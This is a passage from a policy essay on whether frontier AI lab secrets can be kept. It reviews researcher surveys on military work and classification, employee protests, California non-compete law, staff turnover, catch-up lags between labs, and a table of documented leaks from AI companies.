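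Aiken and colleagues then gave respondents a list of downsides to such work and asked which they personally found compelling. Among the 76 who answered, the most common choice was discomfort with how the department might use the work. Other common choices were paperwork, "security clearance and classification requirements", under-resourced projects and limits on publishing.

People who liked the idea of Pentagon work chose the clearance and classification item more often than people who disliked it. Only about one of the 17 respondents with a negative view ticked it. They had apparently decided against military work on other grounds, which counts against the idea that secrecy itself causes the opposition. Those willing to do the work apparently saw the clearance as a nuisance. But the question was about volunteering for a new defence project, and a researcher might feel differently if an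 official classified the project she was already working on. The item also combined clearances with classification, and a person might mind only one of them.

The same survey bears on Aschenbrenner's belief that researchers will join a state project out of duty once they see the danger. Aiken and colleagues asked what would make respondents more willing to work on a Pentagon contract. Among those who already felt positive, 40 percent said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would, but only 9 percent of those who felt negative agreed, or about three people. Answers to a 2020 survey are a poor guide to what someone would do in a real crisis, as the fission physicists' change of mind shows. Still, an appeal to the Chinese threat may mostly persuade people who would have joined anyway.

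More than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority trusted American technology companies in general that much, and the same was true of the US government and the military. Perhaps people choose employers they trust, or come to think well of the company that pays them. Either way, a researcher who accepts her lab's secrecy may do so because she trusts managers she knows, and she might not trust another company as much.

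These samples are small and may be unrepresentative. Aiken and colleagues reported a response rate of 4 percent, but CSET later put it at 1.4 percent, with 164 responses. Aiken and colleagues also tested an invitation that didn't mention national security, and it made no discernible difference to how many people replied.

A larger study by the research organisation RAND had similar results. RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from Silicon Valley, defence contractors and the alumni of leading computer science departments between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET. Only 1.1 percent of the people RAND approached responded.

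### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

The evidence above predates ChatGPT. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they emailed researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and most wanted advanced AI models to be open source. When asked how governments should change their funding for AI, respondents were much less enthusiastic about military research than about healthcare and education.

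A preference for open models conflicts with company secrecy as much as with classification. But 77 percent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, which lose little from openness and gain access to models they could not afford to train. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define "open source", so some respondents may have meant releasing the weights and others the code.

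Few respondents seemed preoccupied by secrecy. Of the written answers to a survey question about their greatest worry about AI, 0.6 percent concerned a lack of clarity about how developers build their models, and 0.2 percent mentioned international rivalry. Respondents may still have disliked secrecy even if it was not their greatest worry.

Other recent surveys are weak evidence of what AI researchers think because they sampled other groups. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) surveyed and interviewed commercial AI firms. Nearly 65 percent of participants were at least somewhat comfortable with the Defense Department using AI for lethal purposes, and 11 percent were not. The cost and difficulty of government contracts seemed to deter firms more than ethics did. But managers who answer questions about defence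 contracts may already be interested in winning one, and may not share their researchers' views. In spring 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners, nearly a quarter of whom had served in government for 20 years or more.

None of these surveys asked researchers whether they would accept classification of work they were already doing, or whether they would rather keep a secret for their employer or for the state, and no other survey seems to have done so. A good survey would describe the same discovery and working conditions to everyone and vary only who ordered the secrecy.

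### Discomfort with company secrecy

Some researchers have resented company secrecy even when no government was involved. *Doing science while keeping trade secrets* (Snapper, 1992) describes a case study of software researchers who felt a conflict between keeping their employers' trade secrets and their commitment to the scientific community. Snapper argued that trade secrecy harmed AI research more than research in other industries, partly because of the nature of software research and partly because of the patent and copyright rules that companies used alongside trade secrets.

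One old case study shows that researchers do not automatically accept company secrecy, but we cannot judge from it how common the conflict is. A researcher who joins a frontier lab today also has far more warning of the rules than one who joined a software company then. The employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 accepted that their companies could keep trade secrets. Attitudes may have softened since Snapper wrote, or people who feel strongly about open science may now avoid the frontier labs.

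### From Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

Researchers have publicly protested their employers' military work, and their letters are often more specific than survey answers. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in surveillance images, and Google took an 18-month contract to help. Google employees protested in 2018, and several resigned. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59 percent of researchers supported Google's decision and 9 percent opposed it.

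In early 2026 Anthropic tried to revise its Pentagon contract to rule out the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign companies. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In March Anthropic sued, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting their competitor.

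Staff at other labs had already started writing letters. Google AI employees wrote one to Dean, according to The Decoder, which also reports that about 175 people at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI were early signatories of another, "We Will Not Be Divided". It had nearly 900 signatures by the time Anthropic sued. The signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the others would give in. In a passage quoted in HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, they said this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company also asked those companies to refuse, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

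In April, while Google was negotiating to supply its Gemini model for classified work, employees wrote to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatures, and other news organisations reported more than 600.

| Letter | Signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | More than 3,000 Google employees | Cancel the project, and adopt a policy that Google and its contractors will never build warfare technology |
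| Letter to Jeff Dean, February 2026 | More than 100 Google AI employees | Do not let Gemini be used to spy on American citizens or to run autonomous weapons without human oversight |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI | Keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight |
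| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | About 600 Google employees | Refuse all classified work for the Pentagon |

Only the last letter is about classification. Its signatories objected to the uses they feared classification would hide from them, such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). The February letters were compatible with classified work that respected the two limits. Anthropic, whose position the February signatories supported, had been supplying models for use on classified networks since at least 2025.

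### Signatures and resignations

About 600 people signed the letter, a small share of the parent company's roughly 190,000 employees, though most of those employees do not work on AI. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Because people chose whether to sign, we cannot tell what the rest thought. Some probably agreed with the letter but feared for their job or visa, and others must have been happy with the contract or indifferent to it.

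Fewer people act on their objections than say they will. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Nolan could name one person who had left over it, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had not announced that it would build such weapons and about 80 percent of Zhang's respondents worked in academia. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, particularly for someone with unvested shares.

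Protest also seems to have become less effective. Google signed its classified contract in April despite the letter, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that employees' leverage now appears limited. The Next Web reports that by then Google had dropped the language about weapons from its AI principles, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel. Even in 2018, the outcome depended on the employer. Some Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract that year, but it bid and won.

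### Four objections and what classification would trigger

The Project Maven protest was against military contracts, so it is only indirect evidence about secrecy, though people who predict that researchers would resist classification often cite it. Surveys and letters contain at least four separate objections, and classifying a lab's research would provoke some of them more than others.

Military use is the objection that appears most often. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Classification need not involve any of these uses. An official could classify an attack on a cipher just to keep it from criminals until banks had replaced the cipher. But an agency that classifies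 an attack will normally also learn how it works. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking. A cryptographer could reasonably suspect that the agency would use an attack to read foreign messages before letting anyone fix the weakness.

*Distrust of a particular government* depends on who is in office and where the researcher comes from. An Anthropic employee who watched the administration punish her company might refuse secrecy orders from this president but accept them from the next. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents with first degrees from China rated the US military 0.56 and Google 1.71, though fewer than 20 of them rated each. Classification raises this objection directly because it requires a lifelong promise of secrecy, and the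 person signing cannot know who will run the government in ten years.

Losing the right to publish matters less at a frontier lab than at a university. A researcher whose employer already forbids her to publish a training method loses little more if the government forbids it too. She would lose more in a field where her lab still publishes, such as safety research or, as recently as July 2026, cryptography. In the CSET survey, fewer people said looser publication limits would make them more willing to take a Pentagon contract than said humanitarian projects or basic research would.

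*Opposition to secrecy as such*, like that of Snapper's software researchers, applies to companies and governments alike, so it cannot explain why someone would accept her employer's secrecy but reject the state's. Anyone who holds this view strongly is also unlikely to have stayed long at a frontier lab, unless the lab releases its models.

A lab researcher who resisted classification would therefore probably object mainly to what the government might do with her work, or to the people running the government. If so, her resistance should depend on which agency gives the order. Aiken and colleagues asked 67 respondents to rate several federal agencies. Most rated the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology favourably, while opinions of the NSA leaned slightly unfavourable. A civilian agency that had no use for an attack on a cipher might meet less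 resistance than the NSA if it imposed the same rule. I think this is the most useful prediction from the surveys, but nobody has tested it.

### Researchers who accept clearances

Many scientists have no such objection. The NSA and the American nuclear weapons laboratories employ thousands of mathematicians, physicists and engineers who do classified work, some for their whole careers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that its models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for work that included nuclear security, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. So at least some frontier lab employees had voluntarily obtained clearances.

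That June the Army created an "Innovation Corps", a reserve unit for technology executives. Its first members included the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence software company, according to Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (2025). Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, who had previously run OpenAI's research, were also among the first members.

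People have also moved from government to the labs. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. Neither is an AI researcher, so their moves are better evidence that the labs welcome former officials than that researchers accept state secrecy.

In the CSET survey, people who had worked on a Defense Department project were more positive about doing so than people who had not. Familiarity may have reassured them, or they may have taken the work because they already approved of it. The same uncertainty applies to the scientists at Los Alamos, who knew about the secrecy when they applied. The cryptographer who joined a private lab and later learns that she needs a clearance did not choose classified work. But she may not be very different from people who did, since RAND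 found more similarities than differences between the attitudes of engineers in Silicon Valley and at defence contractors.

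## How fast technical secrets spread when researchers change jobs

A researcher who fully accepts her employer's secrecy can still carry its methods to a rival by taking a job there and doing it well. How often this happens depends on how easily researchers can change jobs, how many of them know the same secrets, and how many of those who leave pass the secrets on. The law on changing jobs is fairly clear, and several firms have tracked turnover at the labs, but nobody seems to have measured how many departing researchers pass secrets on.

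### California's ban on non-competes

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs about an hour's drive away. Labs in California can't enforce a non-compete against a researcher who leaves, though they would have some hope of doing so in most other states. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a business. The text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) requires judges to read the ban broadly. A newer provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, makes such a contract unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. An employer that signs or tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

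A company might hope to use trade secret law to keep a former employee out of a new job, through the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. A court can apply the doctrine without evidence that she took anything or plans to, if it presumes that she could not do the new work without drawing on her old employer's secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying Illinois law used this reasoning to keep a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months.

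California's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court bar someone from a new job because the work would inevitably draw on a former employer's trade secrets. LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* summarises the main case, from 2002. Douglas Whyte handled Home Depot and other large accounts for the lock maker Schlage, then went to its competitor Kwikset. A California appeals court held that Schlage needed evidence of actual or threatened misappropriation to get an injunction, and that the similarity of the two jobs was not enough.

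Evidence of that kind can be very hard to find. A start-up called Hooked Media sued Apple after Apple hired its engineers and gave them similar work. Within weeks of being hired, according to JD Supra, one of them produced a detailed plan for a recommendation system much like Hooked's, and an expert thought the two companies' source code was similar. In 2020 a California appeals court still ruled for Apple, because this evidence suggested only that the engineers had used knowledge and skills they gained at Hooked. The law firm Proskauer notes that Hooked also accused Apple of hiring the engineers knowing they would rely on what they had learned there, but the court did not think that was enough either.

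A lab in California can sue over copied files, but it can't make a departing researcher wait until her knowledge is out of date before joining a competitor. It can only pay her enough to stay, which may be one reason unvested shares matter so much there.

### What the ban did for Silicon Valley

Secrecy at the frontier labs depends on the law of California, which for 150 years has encouraged engineers to change jobs. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Gilson argued that this law made Silicon Valley rich. He compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, which had declined over the same period. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose history of the two places he relied on, had credited California's relaxed business culture. Gilson thought that culture grew out of the law, since Massachusetts enforced non-competes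 and California did not.

His argument depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and experience needed to make an idea work. Unlike a published paper, this knowledge spreads mainly through the people who have it. When an engineer moved between firms in Silicon Valley, her new employer gained some of what her old one had learned. Each firm would have liked to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, but if every firm had kept its engineers, none would have gained. California's ban on non-competes took that choice away. The state adopted the ban in the 1870s while assembling a legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English law, so its benefit to the computer industry was an accident.

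Gilson concluded that companies may be worth more where the law protects their secrets somewhat less, and he warned that the doctrine of inevitable disclosure could undo California's advantage. But he compared only two regions, which differed in many other ways. He also advised other states not to copy California's rule without considering their own industries, because companies may invest less in research if they expect to lose the results.

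Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested whether workers change jobs more often in California, which bans noncompete agreements. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer as the month before. On average, about 2 percent of the college-educated men they studied in the computer industry changed employers each month. In Silicon Valley the rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher, or roughly 40 percent above the average. Computer clusters elsewhere in California had similar rates to Silicon Valley's, which fits an effect of state law better than a cause peculiar to the Valley. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people in other states. The ban seems to permit job-hopping without causing it, and people change jobs where their industry rewards them for it, as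 frontier AI does with extremely high rewards.

Fallick and colleagues counted job moves, so their study doesn't show how much knowledge the movers took with them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002) pointed out that mobility may help the region innovate while sometimes harming individual firms. A lab that loses its best training method is still harmed, even if the Bay Area as a whole benefits.

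### Notice periods at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's business. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, which draws on a spring 2025 Business Insider report, former employees said that six-month non-competes were common there, including for people who worked on the Gemini models. Some senior researchers had agreed to a year. TechSpot adds that some of them spent the time on garden leave, during which the company paid them in full but didn't let them work elsewhere. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

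Terms like these are not unusual in Britain. The law firm CMS says in a guide for employers that they are mainly for senior executives, people who deal with important customers, and employees with access to confidential information. Most researchers at a frontier lab belong to the last group. A researcher who moved from London to San Francisco might ask a Californian judge to disregard her contract, since the state's ban applies wherever she signed it, but this would probably not influence an English court.

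Some DeepMind employees hated the arrangement. One former employee asked TechSpot's source who would want to hire someone to start in a year, which is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to get out of their notice periods and non-competes. He told people not to sign these contracts. His complaint is believable, though he worked for a competitor that might have wanted to hire them.

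DeepMind's rule also complicates the idea that researchers find company secrecy easy to live with. A cleared engineer at an American defence contractor can move to another contractor within days, as long as she keeps the secrets. A DeepMind researcher might have had to wait a year before starting another job, even though no government had restricted him. Researchers resented the company's rule, which was harsher in this respect.

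### Who leaves, and where they go

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which tracks more than 650 million people's careers, found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recruits, DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. According to Dataconomy, these are the shares still at the company at the end of their second year. If equal proportions left in each year, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of its recruits annually and OpenAI about 18 percent, though many of those who left presumably did not go to a rival.

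Researchers who changed jobs often went to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that an engineer was eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. This must be partly because OpenAI and DeepMind had more people to lose. Still, no lab was better placed than Anthropic to learn what its rivals knew, even if it never asked new hires about their old employers' work.

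That summer Meta tried to take the lead in AI by spending heavily on staff for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg often made offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, the same sum that Aschenbrenner had, a year earlier, imagined a Chinese lab offering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's salaries because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists all three researchers in OpenAI's Zurich office as joining Meta in June 2025. It is an automated tally of press reports, so it is a rough guide at best.

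Several of Meta's recruits had already left by August 2026, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng had just become the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. A researcher with a career like this has signed secrecy agreements with several competing companies, and may find it difficult to remember what she learned at each.

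The most recent figures come from the British company Zeki Data, which followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each person who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

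These ratios make Anthropic look less prone to leaks than it is, because they depend on hiring as well as departures. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22, even though the same number of people left with secrets. Zeki also reports that since 2022 technical staff has grown by an average of 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. If both grew at those rates in 2025, OpenAI lost about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and Anthropic lost about 7.

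Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Specialists in language models and systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2 percent of leavers but 15.6 percent of joiners. DeepMind was therefore losing expertise in the field where secrets are probably most valuable. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

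Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that these losses coincided with stricter publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and was delaying some of them by six months so that competitors could not benefit. If the stricter rules drove researchers out, DeepMind may have lost more secrets than it protected. But staff also told Nolan about low morale, rivals' money and the pressure to build products. And a researcher who mainly wanted to publish would be unlikely to choose OpenAI or Anthropic, which withhold many of their own methods. Most of those who left seem to have moved to another secretive employer, so they probably didn't leave because of secrecy itself.

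### A rough calculation for one secret

We can combine turnover with the number of people who know a secret to estimate how long it might last. Suppose 50 people at a lab know a training method, 15 percent of them leave for rivals each year, and 20 percent of those leavers pass it on. The expected number of transfers is then

50 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 1.5 a year.

If transfers happen independently and at random times, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With 1.5 transfers expected in a year, the chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or about 22 percent. With 10 holders, the expected number is 0.3 and the chance of no transfer is about 74 percent.

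| People who know the secret | Expected transfers a year | Chance of none in a year | Time by which a first transfer is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 74% | 2 years 4 months |
| 50 | 1.5 | 22% | 5½ months |
| 200 | 6 | 0.2% | 6 weeks |

Compartmentalization therefore helps a lot if it can get the number of people who know a secret down to ten. Aschenbrenner thought dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a breakthrough, which would put most labs nearer the second row.

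The inputs are guesses. The 15 percent figure is about right for everyone who leaves a lab but probably high for those who go to rivals. At DeepMind, about 60 percent of leavers went to the three competitors named above. No data support the 20 percent figure for leavers who pass the method on, and the result is very sensitive to it. The chance that 50 people keep the method secret for a year rises from 22 to 69 percent if only 5 percent of leavers pass it on, and falls to about 2 percent if half do.

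Researchers also leave in groups. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and OpenAI's Zurich researchers went to Meta together. Suppose the 50 holders always left in threes, and the members of each trio either all passed on the method or all kept quiet. The expected number of transfers would still be 1.5, but the chance of a year without any would be 61 percent. A lab may also lose hardly anyone for months and then many at once when a lock-up on its shares ends. Once a rival has the method, its own staff can take it elsewhere, so a count of transfers from the first lab understates how far the method will spread.

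DeepMind's non-competes prevent some departures by deterring rivals from hiring, but their main effect is to delay what leavers bring. If a method is valuable for one year and every leaver has to wait six months, anyone who resigns in the second half of the year arrives too late. The expected number of useful transfers halves to 0.75, and the chance of none rises from 22 to 47 percent. With a one-year wait, no leaver arrives in time. California forbids non-competes, though I find it hard to think of another measure that would protect a fast-moving lab's methods so well.

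The same arithmetic applies if a government classifies the method. The threat of prison should make researchers who leave less likely to talk. But if it halves the share who talk from 20 to 10 percent while strict security doubles departures from 15 to 30 percent, the expected number of transfers is still 1.5. How well the secret keeps therefore depends partly on whether researchers would accept state secrecy, even if they all obey the law while employed.

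### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can count the transfers, so people often estimate how long other developers take to match the leading models. Most such estimates compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

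Other measures give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on its general capabilities index for the first part of that year, up from about three in October 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

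Followers also look better on tests they can study in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The true lag is therefore probably longer than Raschka's three months. For methods that a lab uses before it releases a model, the lag is longer than any of these figures, because they are measured only from the release.

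Even so, a lead can shrink faster than its holders expect. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), though these benchmarks did not specifically test hacking.

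### Catching up without a leak

Gaps of a few months between labs are weak evidence that secrets spread when researchers change jobs, even though one might expect gaps of years if secrets lasted that long. The turnover figures mostly describe moves between American companies, while the gaps are mostly between American and Chinese labs, and there is little sign that researchers are moving from OpenAI to Moonshot in similar numbers. Chinese labs have several other ways to catch up, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines.

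AI labs can invent techniques themselves. DeepSeek developed its own techniques for saving computing power, and a company with few chips has a strong reason to look for them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributed Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 to good work in well-known areas such as data and algorithms.

Developers can also reconstruct a method from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had said little about how it worked. Just knowing that something is possible helps, and DeepSeek and several other labs had that knowledge once o1 was out. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it could be done.

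The most effective shortcut is probably distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. A developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Claude's text, when about 4 billion can be enough to transfer a good deal of reasoning ability. It guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less computing power. Confidentiality agreements and security clearances would not stop distillation, because it doesn't require any employee to leak secrets.

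A long gap would be just as poor evidence that the secrets were safe. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a copy. Raschka's 93-day gap would therefore be consistent with every secret leaking at once or with none leaking at all. A shortage of chips can delay a follower even longer, however much it knows.

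Companies' spending is somewhat better evidence. MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models. A company that steadily received the leading labs' training methods could presumably skip many of those experiments. This suggests that both companies still have to do most of the work themselves, whatever they learn from the labs' former employees or anyone else.

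### Moving faster than the secrets spread

Defenders of company secrecy can accept that secrets leak and reply that secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. A lab that loses researchers also hires them from other labs, and Gilson would expect it to gain about as much as it loses. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying benefits the labs with the most chips as well as those with the fewest. Changing jobs also lets researchers leave a badly run project for a better one.

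The lab can then try to stay ahead by discovering things faster than they spread. Suppose it finds one important improvement every two months, and each takes six months to reach its rivals. At any time it has about three improvements that they lack. It could raise that to six by making discoveries twice as fast or by keeping each one secret for a year. Aschenbrenner's ten percent slowdown is therefore worthwhile if the extra security makes secrets last more than about 11 percent longer. Security that doubled the life of each secret but halved the pace of research would leave the lab still three improvements ahead. The leading labs may find it easier to keep up the pace in future, because they can make more use of the best AI models in their research.

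A government has less reason to be satisfied with secrets spreading between labs. When knowledge spreads among four American labs, all four improve, but a foreign intelligence service then has four times as many people to approach. The argument for tolerating this spread also works only for secrets that go out of date. A training method that reaches a rival after a year may be of little use by then, but an attack on a cipher that banks still use does just as much damage if thieves learn about it a year late.

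## Leaks from AI labs and from classified weapons programs

How quickly rivals catch up is weak evidence of whether or how a secret leaked. Confirmed leaks are better evidence, though they leave out thefts that nobody noticed. AI labs have had a number of confirmed leaks since 2023. Classified weapons programs are a useful comparison because they also held technical secrets that a rival government badly wanted, and they guarded those secrets with vetting, fences and the threat of execution.

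### Known leaks from the labs

These are some of the best-documented cases in which technical information left a lab or outsiders used a model without permission, though the last is still only an allegation. Linwei Ding's copying at Google is another.

| Lab and date | What got out, and how | When the lab noticed | What followed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of the LLaMA models; someone posted them on a public message board about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers | Almost at once | Hobbyists ran and modified the models, and Meta could not get them back | Unknown, possibly protest |
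| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of its technology; a hacker got into an internal discussion forum | By April 2023 | OpenAI told its staff and board; the public learned in July 2024 | Outside intrusion |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model; a customer's employee uploaded them | Within days | Mistral confirmed the leak and played it down | Carelessness |
| xAI, spring 2025 | A digital key to unreleased and private models; an employee published it with some code | A security firm warned the employee in early March, but the key worked until the end of April | No known misuse | Carelessness |
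| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos; staff had left them in a store that anyone could search | When a journalist asked about them | Anthropic confirmed that the model existed | Carelessness |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About half a million lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code; the company included them in a public release by mistake | Within hours | Copies spread faster than Anthropic could have them removed | Carelessness |
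| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos, then open only to selected organisations; a small group got in through a contractor's systems | About two weeks later, when a journalist asked | Anthropic investigated | Outside intrusion, with an insider's access |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Conversations in an executive meeting room; an engineer allegedly hid a recorder there | Within days of his planting it | Agents arrested him in October | Disputed |

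Half of these leaks were mistakes, and none involved the theft of a lab's best model weights. LLaMA comes closest, but Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers, who only had to apply and accept a licence. That July, Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak of his company's model on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. Mistral had marked the customer's copy so that it could recognise it.

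The intrusion at OpenAI probably exposed more of what Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Employees used the forum to discuss their latest work, so the hacker could read algorithmic insights that would otherwise have stayed mostly in people's heads. The New York Times, which revealed the breach, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives did not tell the FBI. They thought the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and the company had lost no customer data. Aschenbrenner wrote his internal security memo after this breach.

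### The recorder at OpenAI

In 2026, prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of wrapping a thumb-sized, $13.99 recorder in toilet paper and plugging it into the back of a television in a conference room. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), he had used a workplace tool to look up executives' locations, meeting rooms and calendars. Someone using an account linked to his wife had asked a chatbot about continuous recording and encryption. Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, report that people used the room for confidential talks about research, product plans and business opportunities.

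OpenAI's security staff found the recorder on about 30 September but could not read its encrypted memory card. On 5 October Alfozan allegedly came back and looked behind the television. That day staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recorder next to his wallet. OpenAI used its own AI models to help identify him, told the FBI, and gradually cut off his access while agents investigated. The agents arrested him on 9 October, days before his scheduled one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

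On that account, OpenAI responded quickly. But prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). If they are right, the recording went on for weeks before security found anything. OpenAI has seen no sign that anyone took weights, source code or customer data, but a recording of researchers explaining a method could be more useful to a rival than some of the code.

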